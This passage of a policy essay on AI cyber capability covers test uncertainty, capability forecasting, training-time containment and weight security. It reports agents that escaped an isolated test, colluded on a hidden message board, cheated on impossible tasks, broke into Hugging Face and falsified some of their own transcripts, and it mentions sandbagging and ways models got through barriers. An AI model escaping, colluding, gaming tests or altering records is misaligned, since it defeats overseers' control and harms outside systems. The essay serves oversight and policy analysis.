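A test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how hard it is to assign a tier from measurements. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first exploration to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to complete it at all. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had completed it in 6 of 10.

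It looks as though the model's success rate had doubled, but ten attempts leave a lot to chance. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which gives a range of plausible values for the true success rate. If *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded and *n* is the number of attempts, then:

middle of the range = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

distance to either end = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

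For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. If testers repeated the exercise many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For the first checkpoint, *p* is 0.3 and *n* is 10, so the interval is centered on 35.6% and extends 24.8 percentage points in each direction. The last two rows of the table are invented to show the effect of more attempts.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
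|---|---|---|
| No successes in 10 | 0% | 0–28% |
| First checkpoint: 3 of 10 | 30% | 11–60% |
| Newer checkpoint: 6 of 10 | 60% | 31–83% |
| 15 of 50 (invented) | 30% | 19–44% |
| 30 of 50 (invented) | 60% | 46–72% |

The intervals for the two checkpoints overlap widely. If both had the same true success rate, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three successes about 37% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. But the newer checkpoint also finished 3 of 10 attempts at AISI's second simulated network, which no model had completed before, and that suggests a real improvement.

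AISI has set no such rule, but suppose a policy placed a model in a higher tier once it could finish the 32-step attack at least half the time. The first checkpoint's observed success rate is below 50% and the newer one's is above it, but both intervals include 50%, so neither result settles which tier the model belongs in. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would finish three or fewer of ten attempts about 17% of the time. A careful reviewer might clear a model only if its whole interval was below 50%, and place it in the higher tier only if the whole interval was above 50%. With ten attempts, a model would be cleared if it succeeded at most once and placed in the higher tier if it succeeded at least nine times. Two to eight successes would leave its tier undecided.

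The range also affects estimates of the danger. Three successes in ten trials are consistent with a true success rate of either 11% or 60%. An attacker who can make five independent attempts has a 44% chance of succeeding at least once at the lower rate and a 99% chance at the higher rate.

Testers can reduce the uncertainty by running more attempts. They can also count the steps completed, so that failed attempts still provide information. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average in April and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16, although both failed to finish in most or all of their attempts.

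The simulated network also had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but did not conclude that it could attack well-defended ones. OpenAI's Critical threshold is about well-defended targets, so even ten successes in ten attempts on this network would not show whether a model had reached it.

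Reviewers also need to know which checkpoint the testers used. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, identifies the stronger checkpoint in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) as the one Anthropic gave to selected organisations on 7 April. If so, AISI's first published result was for a weaker model than the one already in use.

### Why a low score proves little

With ten attempts, luck can make a model look more or less capable than it is, but several other problems with testing tend to make it look less capable.

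The most common problem is weak elicitation, which means that tests fail to draw out everything a model can do. AISI limits each task in its main set of hacking tests to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. The limit makes results comparable over time, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what models can do. AISI allows 100 million tokens on the simulated networks and expects that more would raise the scores further. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several answers, though it thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated the model.

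An experiment at the research organisation RAND suggests how quickly a reassuring result can go out of date. In an earlier study, people using chatbots from August 2025 had up to eight hours for a set of hacking challenges. The chatbots gave them no statistically significant advantage, and hardly anyone solved the harder challenges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents available in April 2026 on the same challenges. Given simple instructions that required no knowledge of hacking, the agents solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The agents had both newer models and better tools, so the result does not show how much each contributed. The researchers also ran the agents themselves rather than recruiting novices. Still, a developer who had relied on the first study to place its models below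 a threshold for helping novices would have needed to reconsider within months.

Some tests have become too easy. A score close to 100% can show that a model has crossed a low threshold, but not that it remains below a higher one. Epoch AI found that easy tests had hidden a difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The two looked similar on several older tests, but Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits on newer, harder ones.

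A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. Anthropic warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing, and OpenAI lists deliberate underperformance among the risks for which it is still developing tests. Both treat this as a danger to prepare for, and neither claims to have shown that it affects hacking scores. If a model did this, giving it more attempts would not help, because it could fail all of them on purpose.

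Contamination, where a model has seen the test questions in training, inflates scores. OpenAI's new test for Astra addressed that problem, and the security company Irregular keeps its hardest challenges private for the same reason. A suspicious success is usually easier to check than a suspicious failure, because experts can examine a working attack on a new flaw. A high score on fresh problems is therefore good evidence that a model belongs in a higher tier, while a low score is much weaker evidence that it does not. This supports OpenAI's practice of acting when it cannot rule a tier out.

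### Forecasting a tier before training

If developers assign tiers only after testing, the safeguards may come too late for the training run that needed them. Developers could avoid this by forecasting. Model capabilities have risen fairly steadily on many measures, so a developer could extend the trend to the next model, choose safeguards to match, and correct the estimate by testing checkpoints during training. Recent hacking results can be used to test this idea.

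AISI measures the longest hacking task, in hours of expert work, that a model can complete 80% of the time. If that length doubles every *d* months, then:

length after *t* months = length now × 2^(*t*/*d*)

In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time *d* at 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Starting from the 16 minutes AISI reports for Claude Sonnet 4.5, task length would reach 45 minutes after a year under the first estimate and 94 minutes under the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, each eight hours or more, on every attempt.

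The February estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. This shows that no single past model had distorted the trend, but not that the next model will follow it. AISI did not present its curve as a prediction, and it says its evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index to measure how far the models exceeded expectations. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

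A forecast that is wrong by seven months could still be useful if it included a large enough margin. A cautious reviewer could give each new model the tier that the trend would reach 13 months later, which would probably have been enough for Mythos Preview. But many models would then receive safeguards they did not need. On AISI's February trend, the length of the tasks grows nearly sevenfold in 13 months.

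Even a large margin may fail on the hardest tasks, because scores can stay near zero and then rise quickly. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that leading models scored near zero on its hardest private challenges until mid-2025, and about 60% by late autumn. Irregular attributes the rise to better reasoning, training data and tools around the models. Nobody could have predicted it from earlier scores on those challenges, but scores on easier challenges had been improving steadily and might have given some warning.

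Long attacks are especially likely to produce such jumps. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model has the same chance of completing each of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack, and that one failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is then the chance per step multiplied by itself 32 times:

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 92% | 7% |
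| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |

A developer who correctly predicted the chance of success per step as 95%, plus or minus three points, would still have to expect anything from 7% to 52% of attempts at the whole attack to succeed. Real steps differ in difficulty, so the exact figures mean little, but small errors still compound across steps and make a whole attack harder to forecast than its parts.

Testing checkpoints during training should help, since the reviewer has less of the run left to predict. However, Epoch AI found that an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, while the version that Anthropic gave to outside organisations was much stronger. A reviewer who assigned the tier from the early checkpoint and stopped testing would have missed much of the model's advantage over GPT-5.5.

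Anthropic tried to build a forecast into its first policy. Its tests were supposed to leave a buffer, so that a model that passed would still be below the threshold after a sixfold increase in scale. In 2024 the company reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It had used past observations and rough predictions instead. It thought this posed little risk while abilities were improving smoothly, but expected it might need proper predictions later.

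Even an accurate forecast of test scores would not be enough to assign a tier, because OpenAI defines Critical by what a model can do to many real systems and Google DeepMind defines its level by expected harm. The Frontier Model Forum lists the relation between test results and real risk as an open question. It suggests that developers first use training compute to identify models that need attention, then compare each one with a reference model. Only the first step can happen before training.

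A forecast therefore works better as a provisional tier that later tests can overturn than as a final one. Developers have already acted on provisional judgments like this. In June 2025, OpenAI described how it was strengthening its safeguards as its models approached High capability in biology.

The presumption works better for some kinds of run than others. Fine-tuning starts from a model that someone can already test, much as a laboratory experiment starts from a known organism. In case B, a reviewer could have used Astra's tier as the minimum for GPT-6 Cyber and then considered whether training on attacks might justify a higher one. The same approach suits retraining gpt-oss in case A, although the developer would also have to allow for abilities that the first tests failed to elicit.

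A new general model, as in case C, has no such starting point. Its developer can forecast only from the trend and the previous model, and both were poor guides for Mythos Preview. A forecast for the virus model in case D would be mostly guesswork, because even someone who predicted its scores well would not know whether its designs worked in a laboratory. In case E there is no training run to forecast, so the developer would have to predict how much other people's tools will improve.

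## Containing a model that is still being trained

Containment means keeping a pathogen inside the space where people work with it. The biosafety level a laboratory chooses determines which barriers it needs. Sealed cabinets and protective clothing separate the pathogen from the staff, while airlocks and air filters separate the room from the outside. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents also limit entry to people on an access list, keep an inventory of what they hold, and require staff to report any theft, loss or release.

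All of these measures assume that the pathogen is in a particular place. A model's weights are files that can exist in many copies, and a running copy can act on any computer it can reach. Containment of a model can therefore end in three ways:

- **Escape:** the model acts outside the environment in which the developer meant to keep it.
- **Theft:** someone copies the weights without permission.
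- **Publication:** the developer deliberately releases the weights and cannot take them back.

Laboratory practice helps with each of these to a different degree.

| Laboratory practice | Escape | Theft | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | Useful, but the model may search for gaps | Useful for keeping thieves out and slowing them down | No longer apply |
| Access lists | Must cover the model's own accounts as well as staff | Useful | Anyone has access |
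| Inventories | Little use | A copied file is not missing | Nobody can count the copies |
| Incident reports | Useful if the model has not altered the records | Useful as a warning, but cannot recover the weights | Too late to stop misuse |

The virus model in case D only completes sequences, so it has no means of escaping, though someone could steal it or its makers could publish it. A model trained with reinforcement learning to attack computers, as in case B, could also escape, because it acts through tools.

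### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a running copy of a model that uses tools to carry out a task. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, and it intended the agents to have no access to the internet or to one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company never planned to release.

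OpenAI let three outside researchers study what the agents had done. Two came from METR, which tests advanced models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such models under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that the tests involved tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them joined an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack.

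Many of the agents had been stuck on impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group. The agents soon found a way to get the answers by cheating, but wrongly concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. The attack could not have improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the program did not check how they got their answers.

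The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Some also copied private test data to a public page. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that they entered an account at another service and systems used by a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. They then returned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a group of research computers. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data.

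Afterwards, OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights, paused some training and tightened its security. California has since sued the company. The state's attorney general called the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The break-in happened during testing, but the behaviour behind it began in training. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and two weeks later an agent reached the internet. OpenAI found that during one training run that contributed to the research model, unauthorised communication became more common, as did attempts to probe the surrounding systems. The training process went on to reward those attempts. A reviewer who had checked the model's behaviour only at the start of that run would have missed the change. According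 to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (how far a model acts as its developer intends) as of security.

### Warnings and records

OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents earlier. One of its teams noticed the message board and the internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call let the test continue. On 5 July, after the agents caused an outage, the security team opened an incident and rebuilt the affected service, which also erased the message board. The people leading that response did not know what the board meant and let the tests resume. By 8 July, the agents had built another.

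Laboratory practice applies well to containing a model during training. An incident-reporting system lets someone connect small warning signs that different people have noticed, and it establishes in advance who can stop the work. OpenAI has since adopted clearer rules of this kind. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

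The comparison is weaker for records, because a virus cannot alter a laboratory notebook. The agents in the July incident researched ways to edit or delete the transcripts of their own work. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A developer therefore needs to keep its records where the model cannot change them, or an investigator may be reading an account the model has altered.

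The outside investigation had other limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the researchers say nothing important to their conclusions was lost except where they noted it. Their remit excluded the earlier training runs and the later intrusion into OpenAI's network, so the public account of those events comes from the company. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent investigators to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs.

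### What OpenAI now requires

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives a detailed account in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without live internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
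| Internal use | The internet, staff messages, source code and company systems | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| External use | Customers' tasks and tools | Alignment, automatic filters and later investigation of misuse |

Before a model moves to the next stage, OpenAI must complete a safety review of the model and its safeguards. Biologists do something similar when they show that a weakened strain of a microbe does not need the precautions used for its parent strain. But a model that leaves the research stage may be no less capable than before. OpenAI relaxes the model's isolation because it has evidence that the model will behave well, and evidence of how a model tends to behave is harder to get than evidence of what it can do.

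During the research stage, OpenAI runs the model inside three barriers rather than relying on its good behaviour: a restricted workspace, a virtual machine that separates the work from the computer underneath, and a boundary that cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. Campbell (2026) reported the internet cutoff in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, the model can still practise looking things up because OpenAI built it a large store of saved web pages.

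OpenAI also monitors everything its frontier models generate in research. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts the security team and stops the work automatically. A central system called Control Room can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. A model can generate text only while Control Room allows it, so it also stops if Control Room fails. Any research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety justification, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

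An incident on 20 September suggests that the 35 seconds may matter less than the time people take to decide. An agent in a training run got past the block on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the run for about two and a half hours. That is five times the 30 minutes it had set in August for the most severe alerts, though it may not have put this alert in that class. Automatic stopping should shorten the delay if the monitor detects the breach.

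The stage reviews leave a gap because a training run can last for months and make a model much more capable, all within the research stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule would add checks while the model is changing fastest, but OpenAI says it is still working towards a full safety case.

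### Stolen weights

A developer can lose control of a model that stays inside its environment if someone steals a copy of its weights. The thief can then remove the model's refusals and run it without the developer's filters.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a developer should be able to stop. The scale resembles the biosafety levels, but it is based on the attacker's capability rather than the danger of what could be stolen.

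| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's ordinary cyber operation | A hundred experts, a year, up to $10 million |
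| 5 | A leading state's highest-priority operation | A thousand experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

Developers have mostly promised protection in the lower and middle parts of this range. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended about level 2 for a model that reached its cyber threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic's stronger security standard was meant to stop criminal groups and most other thieves, but not sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company, which puts it a little short of level 3. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was further restricting access to its weights, but did not give a level. These are the companies' own descriptions, and developers have good reasons not to publish the details outsiders would need to check them.

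RAND measured attackers' capability in terms of human experts, and AI may soon make those figures misleading. The July attack involved about 700 agents and took days. The agents gained full control of some research computers, and an agent with that access could in principle copy whatever those computers could reach. They were not trying to steal weights, and OpenAI reports no such theft. But a model in training is effectively an insider, so if a developer's security standard does not cover sophisticated insiders, it may not cover the model either.

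Inventories of model checkpoints help little against theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place. A biological inventory can reveal a missing vial, though it may not reveal that a thief took a few drops of a culture to grow more. An inventory does tell developers which checkpoints exist and need guarding. They should guard each checkpoint from the moment it is saved, because they may not learn how dangerous it is until they test it.

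The size of the files gives the developer an advantage that a biologist lacks. A dangerous quantity of virus fits in a pocket, whereas the weights of a large model may take hours or months to send over a slow connection. If each weight takes up 16 bits, then:

copying time = number of weights × 16 bits ÷ connection speed

| Connection speed, in bits per second | 32 billion weights | 1 trillion weights |
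|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 51 seconds | 27 minutes |
| 100 million | 85 minutes | 44 hours |
| 1 million | 6 days | 6 months |

A large model's weights take up a lot of storage, so a developer can slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves the computers that hold them. Anthropic described an early version of such a limit in 2025. The limit gives the developer more time to notice a theft but does not prevent one. A thief could shrink the files by storing each weight less precisely, or use several connections at once. The limit gives much less protection to a small specialised model, such as the virus model in case D, because its files are smaller.

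Once someone steals a complete copy of the model, the developer cannot recover it. The thief can make identical copies, which do not weaken with age as a stored culture might. But unlike an escaped virus, a stolen model does not spread from person to person by itself, and someone has to provide the processors to run it.

### Published weights

OpenAI deliberately ended gpt-oss's containment when it published the model's weights. A laboratory can send a dangerous microbe to a named colleague with suitable facilities, and can later ask for it to be destroyed. A developer that posts weights for anyone to download does not know who has them. If it finds a dangerous ability a month later, it can take down its own page but cannot delete the copies other people have saved.

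Barriers, access lists and inventories can't contain a model once it is published, so the developer has to judge the risk beforehand. The experiment in case A was valuable because OpenAI ran it before publishing gpt-oss, whereas the altered bird flu viruses already existed when the advisory board considered them. A developer could also start by offering the model only through its own servers, where it can monitor use and withdraw the model if necessary. Even then, better tools could make the model more capable after it is published, as in case E. OpenAI also expects that many models from other developers, including open ones, will soon match the abilities it saw in July.

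### Grading containment by capability

Biosafety levels match containment to risk, so laboratories don't have to buy sealed suits to study harmless bacteria. AI developers have the same reason to match containment to capability. In August, OpenAI required monitoring of models' written reasoning during all training and testing with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models in Astra's class, it extended the requirement to every use with tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the strictest research controls applied to Astra and other cyber work.

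The danger of an organism and the strength of the barrier around it are largely separate, so a biologist can choose a barrier to suit the organism. A more lethal virus, for example, is not necessarily better at getting through an air filter. In cybersecurity the two are connected, because the ability to find unknown software flaws makes a model both more dangerous outside its environment and more likely to get out. OpenAI had tested the environment used in July and judged it sound, but the agents then found flaws in it that nobody had known about.

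The rating may also be too low when the developer needs it, because a model gains ability during a run and tests can understate that ability. The research model behind the July incident was not a new flagship, but was about the size of a model that OpenAI rated High. That rating is one tier below the level at which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the associated risks during development.

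How much containment a model needs depends on how it is run as well as on its capability. OpenAI ran the July tests with reduced safeguards to see what the models could do. When it later gave a model the instructions and software that customers' versions use, the model's tendency to attack the surrounding systems fell more than a hundredfold. The same weights may therefore need stronger barriers in a test than in a product, contrary to the usual assumption that research is the safer setting.

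The best reply to all this is that a developer does not have to build a perfect barrier. It can use several, so that a model which gets through one still has to defeat the others, and it can watch for the first failure. How much safety this adds depends on whether the barriers fail independently. If *p* is the chance that one agent gets through all of them, and *n* agents try separately, then:

chance of at least one escape = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

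Suppose a developer runs 20,000 agents, and each has a 1% chance of getting through the first of three barriers.

| Assumption about the other two barriers | Chance for one agent | Chance that at least one escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of getting through each | 0.0001% | 2% |
| 20% chance of getting through each, because similar skills defeat them all | 0.04% | Over 99.9% |
| The same 20%, but monitoring stops 99% of agents after the first barrier | 0.0004% | 8% |

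Real agents may do better than the formula implies if they share what they learn, as they did in July. The example still shows why monitoring matters so much, because three barriers that a skilled attacker could defeat in similar ways protect less than they seem to, and a monitor that works on a different principle can restore much of the missing protection.

OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That claim deserves some caution because the company had improved its monitoring of such behaviour with hindsight. The September incident is better evidence because the monitor detected a breach that it had not been specifically set up to look for, although the incident also shows that the barriers had failed again.

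Training offline also reduces the risk, because a model that escapes its workspace has fewer places to go. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company tested its new barriers in October by having its strongest models attack them. The models got out of hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI could then strengthen the barriers, but it had tested them with existing models, and the environment was meant for stronger ones.

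Physically disconnecting the data centres would be more secure. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, has objected that research teams would then have to be stationed at data centres around the world, and he doubts that the extra security would justify this. His objection is reasonable for most training, but it is less persuasive for a run that rewards a model for breaking into computers, because an escape could harm people outside the company and the developer knows the run's purpose before it starts. Before the first checkpoint of such a run, the developer should have barriers in place that are designed to contain the most capable model the run might plausibly produce.

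## Weighing defensive benefit against misuse and copying

Strong barriers make an offensive training run safer, but dual-use reviewers also ask whether its benefits justify the remaining risk. This is why the 2026 policy requires a full risk-benefit assessment of potential DGOF research. Developers who train a model to attack computers usually claim that defenders benefit because they can use the same skill to find and repair weaknesses.

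### The defensive argument

That claim depends on three premises:

- attackers will obtain the capability whatever a responsible developer does;
- defenders can use it first;
- defenders can fix the weaknesses they find before anyone exploits them.

If attackers would not otherwise obtain the capability, the developer may create the threat it wants to counter. If defenders get no head start, the training helps both sides at once. If the weaknesses a model finds are not fixed, the model is mainly useful to attackers.

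Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue from the cost of an attack. Skilled hackers are scarce, so they have either concentrated on valuable targets or used crude automated tools on everyone else. An AI agent can tailor an attack to each of thousands of small targets. It need not be very good at this, because an attack pays whenever:

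chance of success × gain from a success > cost of an attempt

At $20 an attempt and $5,000 a success (both figures are invented), an attacker makes money if more than one attempt in 250 succeeds.

Zhuo and colleagues think that filtered training data, refusals and access controls will not stop attackers, who can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. They want defenders to train their own attacking agents so they can predict which weaknesses criminals will exploit. The agents would stay inside audited simulated networks, and developers would use each checkpoint's measured ability to decide where it may operate. Developers would then use records of successful attacks to write patches and train purely defensive agents for general release.

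The economic reasoning is plausible, but it does not show that such attacks are "inevitable", as the paper claims. The paper also warns that restricted models can leak or that others can rebuild them, yet its own plan relies on keeping attacking agents restricted. Five months after the paper appeared, OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment the company had judged sound. Defenders may still need attacking agents, but the benefit depends on containment that developers have not yet shown they can provide.

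Events have supported the premise that attackers will obtain the capability. In February 2026, Zhuo and colleagues called training agents to find unknown flaws "underexplored". In August, the Chinese developer Z.ai said it had trained its GLM-5.3 model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). It planned to publish the weights. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, compared with a best score of 28.9% in the February paper. The two set-ups may have differed, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

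### How much AI helps an attacker

RAND has studied what novices can do with AI, first with human volunteers and then with agents working almost alone. AISI commissioned the first study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 157 people that ran between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to leading 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. All participants attempted three chains of hacking challenges, each representing a whole attack.

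On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical backgrounds. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. The estimates were generally not statistically significant, but a trial of this size can miss an effect that matters. For example, if 80 of the participants were novices, split evenly between the groups, and about 30% of them finished, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 20 points, so the trial could fail to detect a real 18-point improvement.

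The trial may also have understated how much AI could help a determined attacker. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those participants had to follow up at least three times. A determined attacker could avoid refusals by using an open-weight model.

The second study, by Sperisen and colleagues, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a publicly available coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. As described earlier, it solved them all quickly and cheaply. One model also used progress another model had already made on a target, which suggests that a half-repaired system could be easy to attack. But nobody was defending the targets, and the researchers note that testing attacks alone leaves out the help AI gives defenders.

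It is less clear that novices gain the most. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a hacking competition with 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. Experienced teams gained a lot, while less skilled ones did worse. The figures come from Hack The Box, the training company that ran the competition, and a competition is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. A beginner who must steer an agent may also do worse than one who lets it work alone.

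A reviewer needs to know what a new training run would add to the abilities attackers already have. Since April 2026, novices have been able to pay a publicly available AI agent to solve exercises like RAND's, so a run that only gave them that ability would add little. The added danger would come from enabling attacks on well-defended systems, which neither RAND study tested.

### Finding flaws and fixing them in time

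Firefox provides good public evidence that defenders can find and fix flaws first. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the browser in February 2026, more than all sources had reported in any month of 2025. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity and sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. Mozilla later gained access to Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change partly to stronger models and partly to the company's better techniques for directing them.

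These are counts of repairs, not prevented attacks, since nobody knows how many of the flaws a criminal would have found. Still, the flaws were real and were in software people were using.

A patch can also help attackers, who may be able to work out the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update slowly. That precaution is becoming somewhat less effective. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox patches to Mythos Preview, which built working exploits from eight of them. It did the same for eight of 21 patches to the core of Windows, for which it had no source code.

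The ability has since reached open-weight models. Firefox fixes can appear in the browser's public code before the update that contains them is released. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A fix therefore protects users only once they have installed the update, and publishing it early can put them at greater risk until then.

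Even a rich technology company finds it hard to deploy fixes. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes an emergency effort in which more than 250 people used the company's models to find and repair flaws in its own systems. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Follow-up checks then found that not all the fixes engineers had approved were running across the company's machines.

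OpenAI's effort also offers some support for training models to attack. Its agents tried to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated copy of the system, and the company says that only 0.81% of findings were false alarms after this step. A model that can trigger a flaw can show engineers that the flaw is real, but this is a much narrower skill than breaking into a network and moving through it unnoticed. A reviewer could reasonably ask a developer to train only as much attacking ability as the defensive task needs, much as reviewers of pathogen research look for a less dangerous experiment that would answer the same question.

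Attackers have one lasting advantage in that they can tolerate failure better than defenders can. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, argues that AI's technical shortcomings therefore hurt defenders more, especially when attackers do not mind collateral damage. A criminal whose agent fails can try another target, but a hospital whose agent installs a faulty patch may lose the use of its equipment.

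### How the vaccine argument differs

Virologists who support enhancing pathogens make a similar case. They argue that learning which changes would make a virus more dangerous lets health agencies watch for those changes and start work on vaccines early. As noted in the account of US oversight, the experts GAO interviewed were evenly divided on whether this had worked. The case for training models to attack is stronger in two ways.

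One difference between finding software flaws and enhancing a virus is that the flaws already exist. Each of the 22 that Claude found was in a browser people were using, so repairing it removed a real danger. An enhanced virus may have no counterpart in nature, in which case a vaccine against it protects people only from something the laboratory made.

Software patches can also reach users faster than vaccines can reach patients. A software company can write a patch in days and send it to every connected copy at almost no cost. A vaccine needs clinical trials and factories, and then each person has to receive it. Immunity may fade or the virus may change, whereas a properly repaired flaw stays repaired on every machine that installs the update.

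The advantage disappears for equipment that is hard to update. A hospital scanner or a water plant's control system may run for many years on software its maker no longer supports, and the operator may be unable to switch it off for repairs. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* warns that hospitals and schools may struggle to keep up for lack of resources. Finding more flaws in such systems is a bit like identifying a dangerous virus without being able to make a vaccine.

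Separating the benefit from the danger is harder in cybersecurity. A vaccine maker can distribute the vaccine and keep the virus locked up, but a model that finds flaws for defenders is itself dangerous, and it can find flaws in thousands of other programs, including those that nobody maintains. Zhuo and colleagues try to separate the two by releasing only patches and defensive agents. Patches can be separated from the model fairly well, although they can also guide an attacker. It is more doubtful that a defensive agent would stay defensive, since Anthropic found that the same improvements made Mythos Preview better at both patching and exploiting flaws.

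The considerations to weigh differ across the test cases. Retraining gpt-oss in case A produced information about whether to publish a model, a benefit OpenAI could get without releasing the retrained weights. The defensive argument best fits the specialised hacking tool in case B. In case C, the hacking ability came with a general model, so a reviewer would have to weigh it against everything else the model can do. The virus model in case D is like vaccine research in that its benefits would arrive slowly even if its predictions were good.

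### Copying, and what a delay is worth

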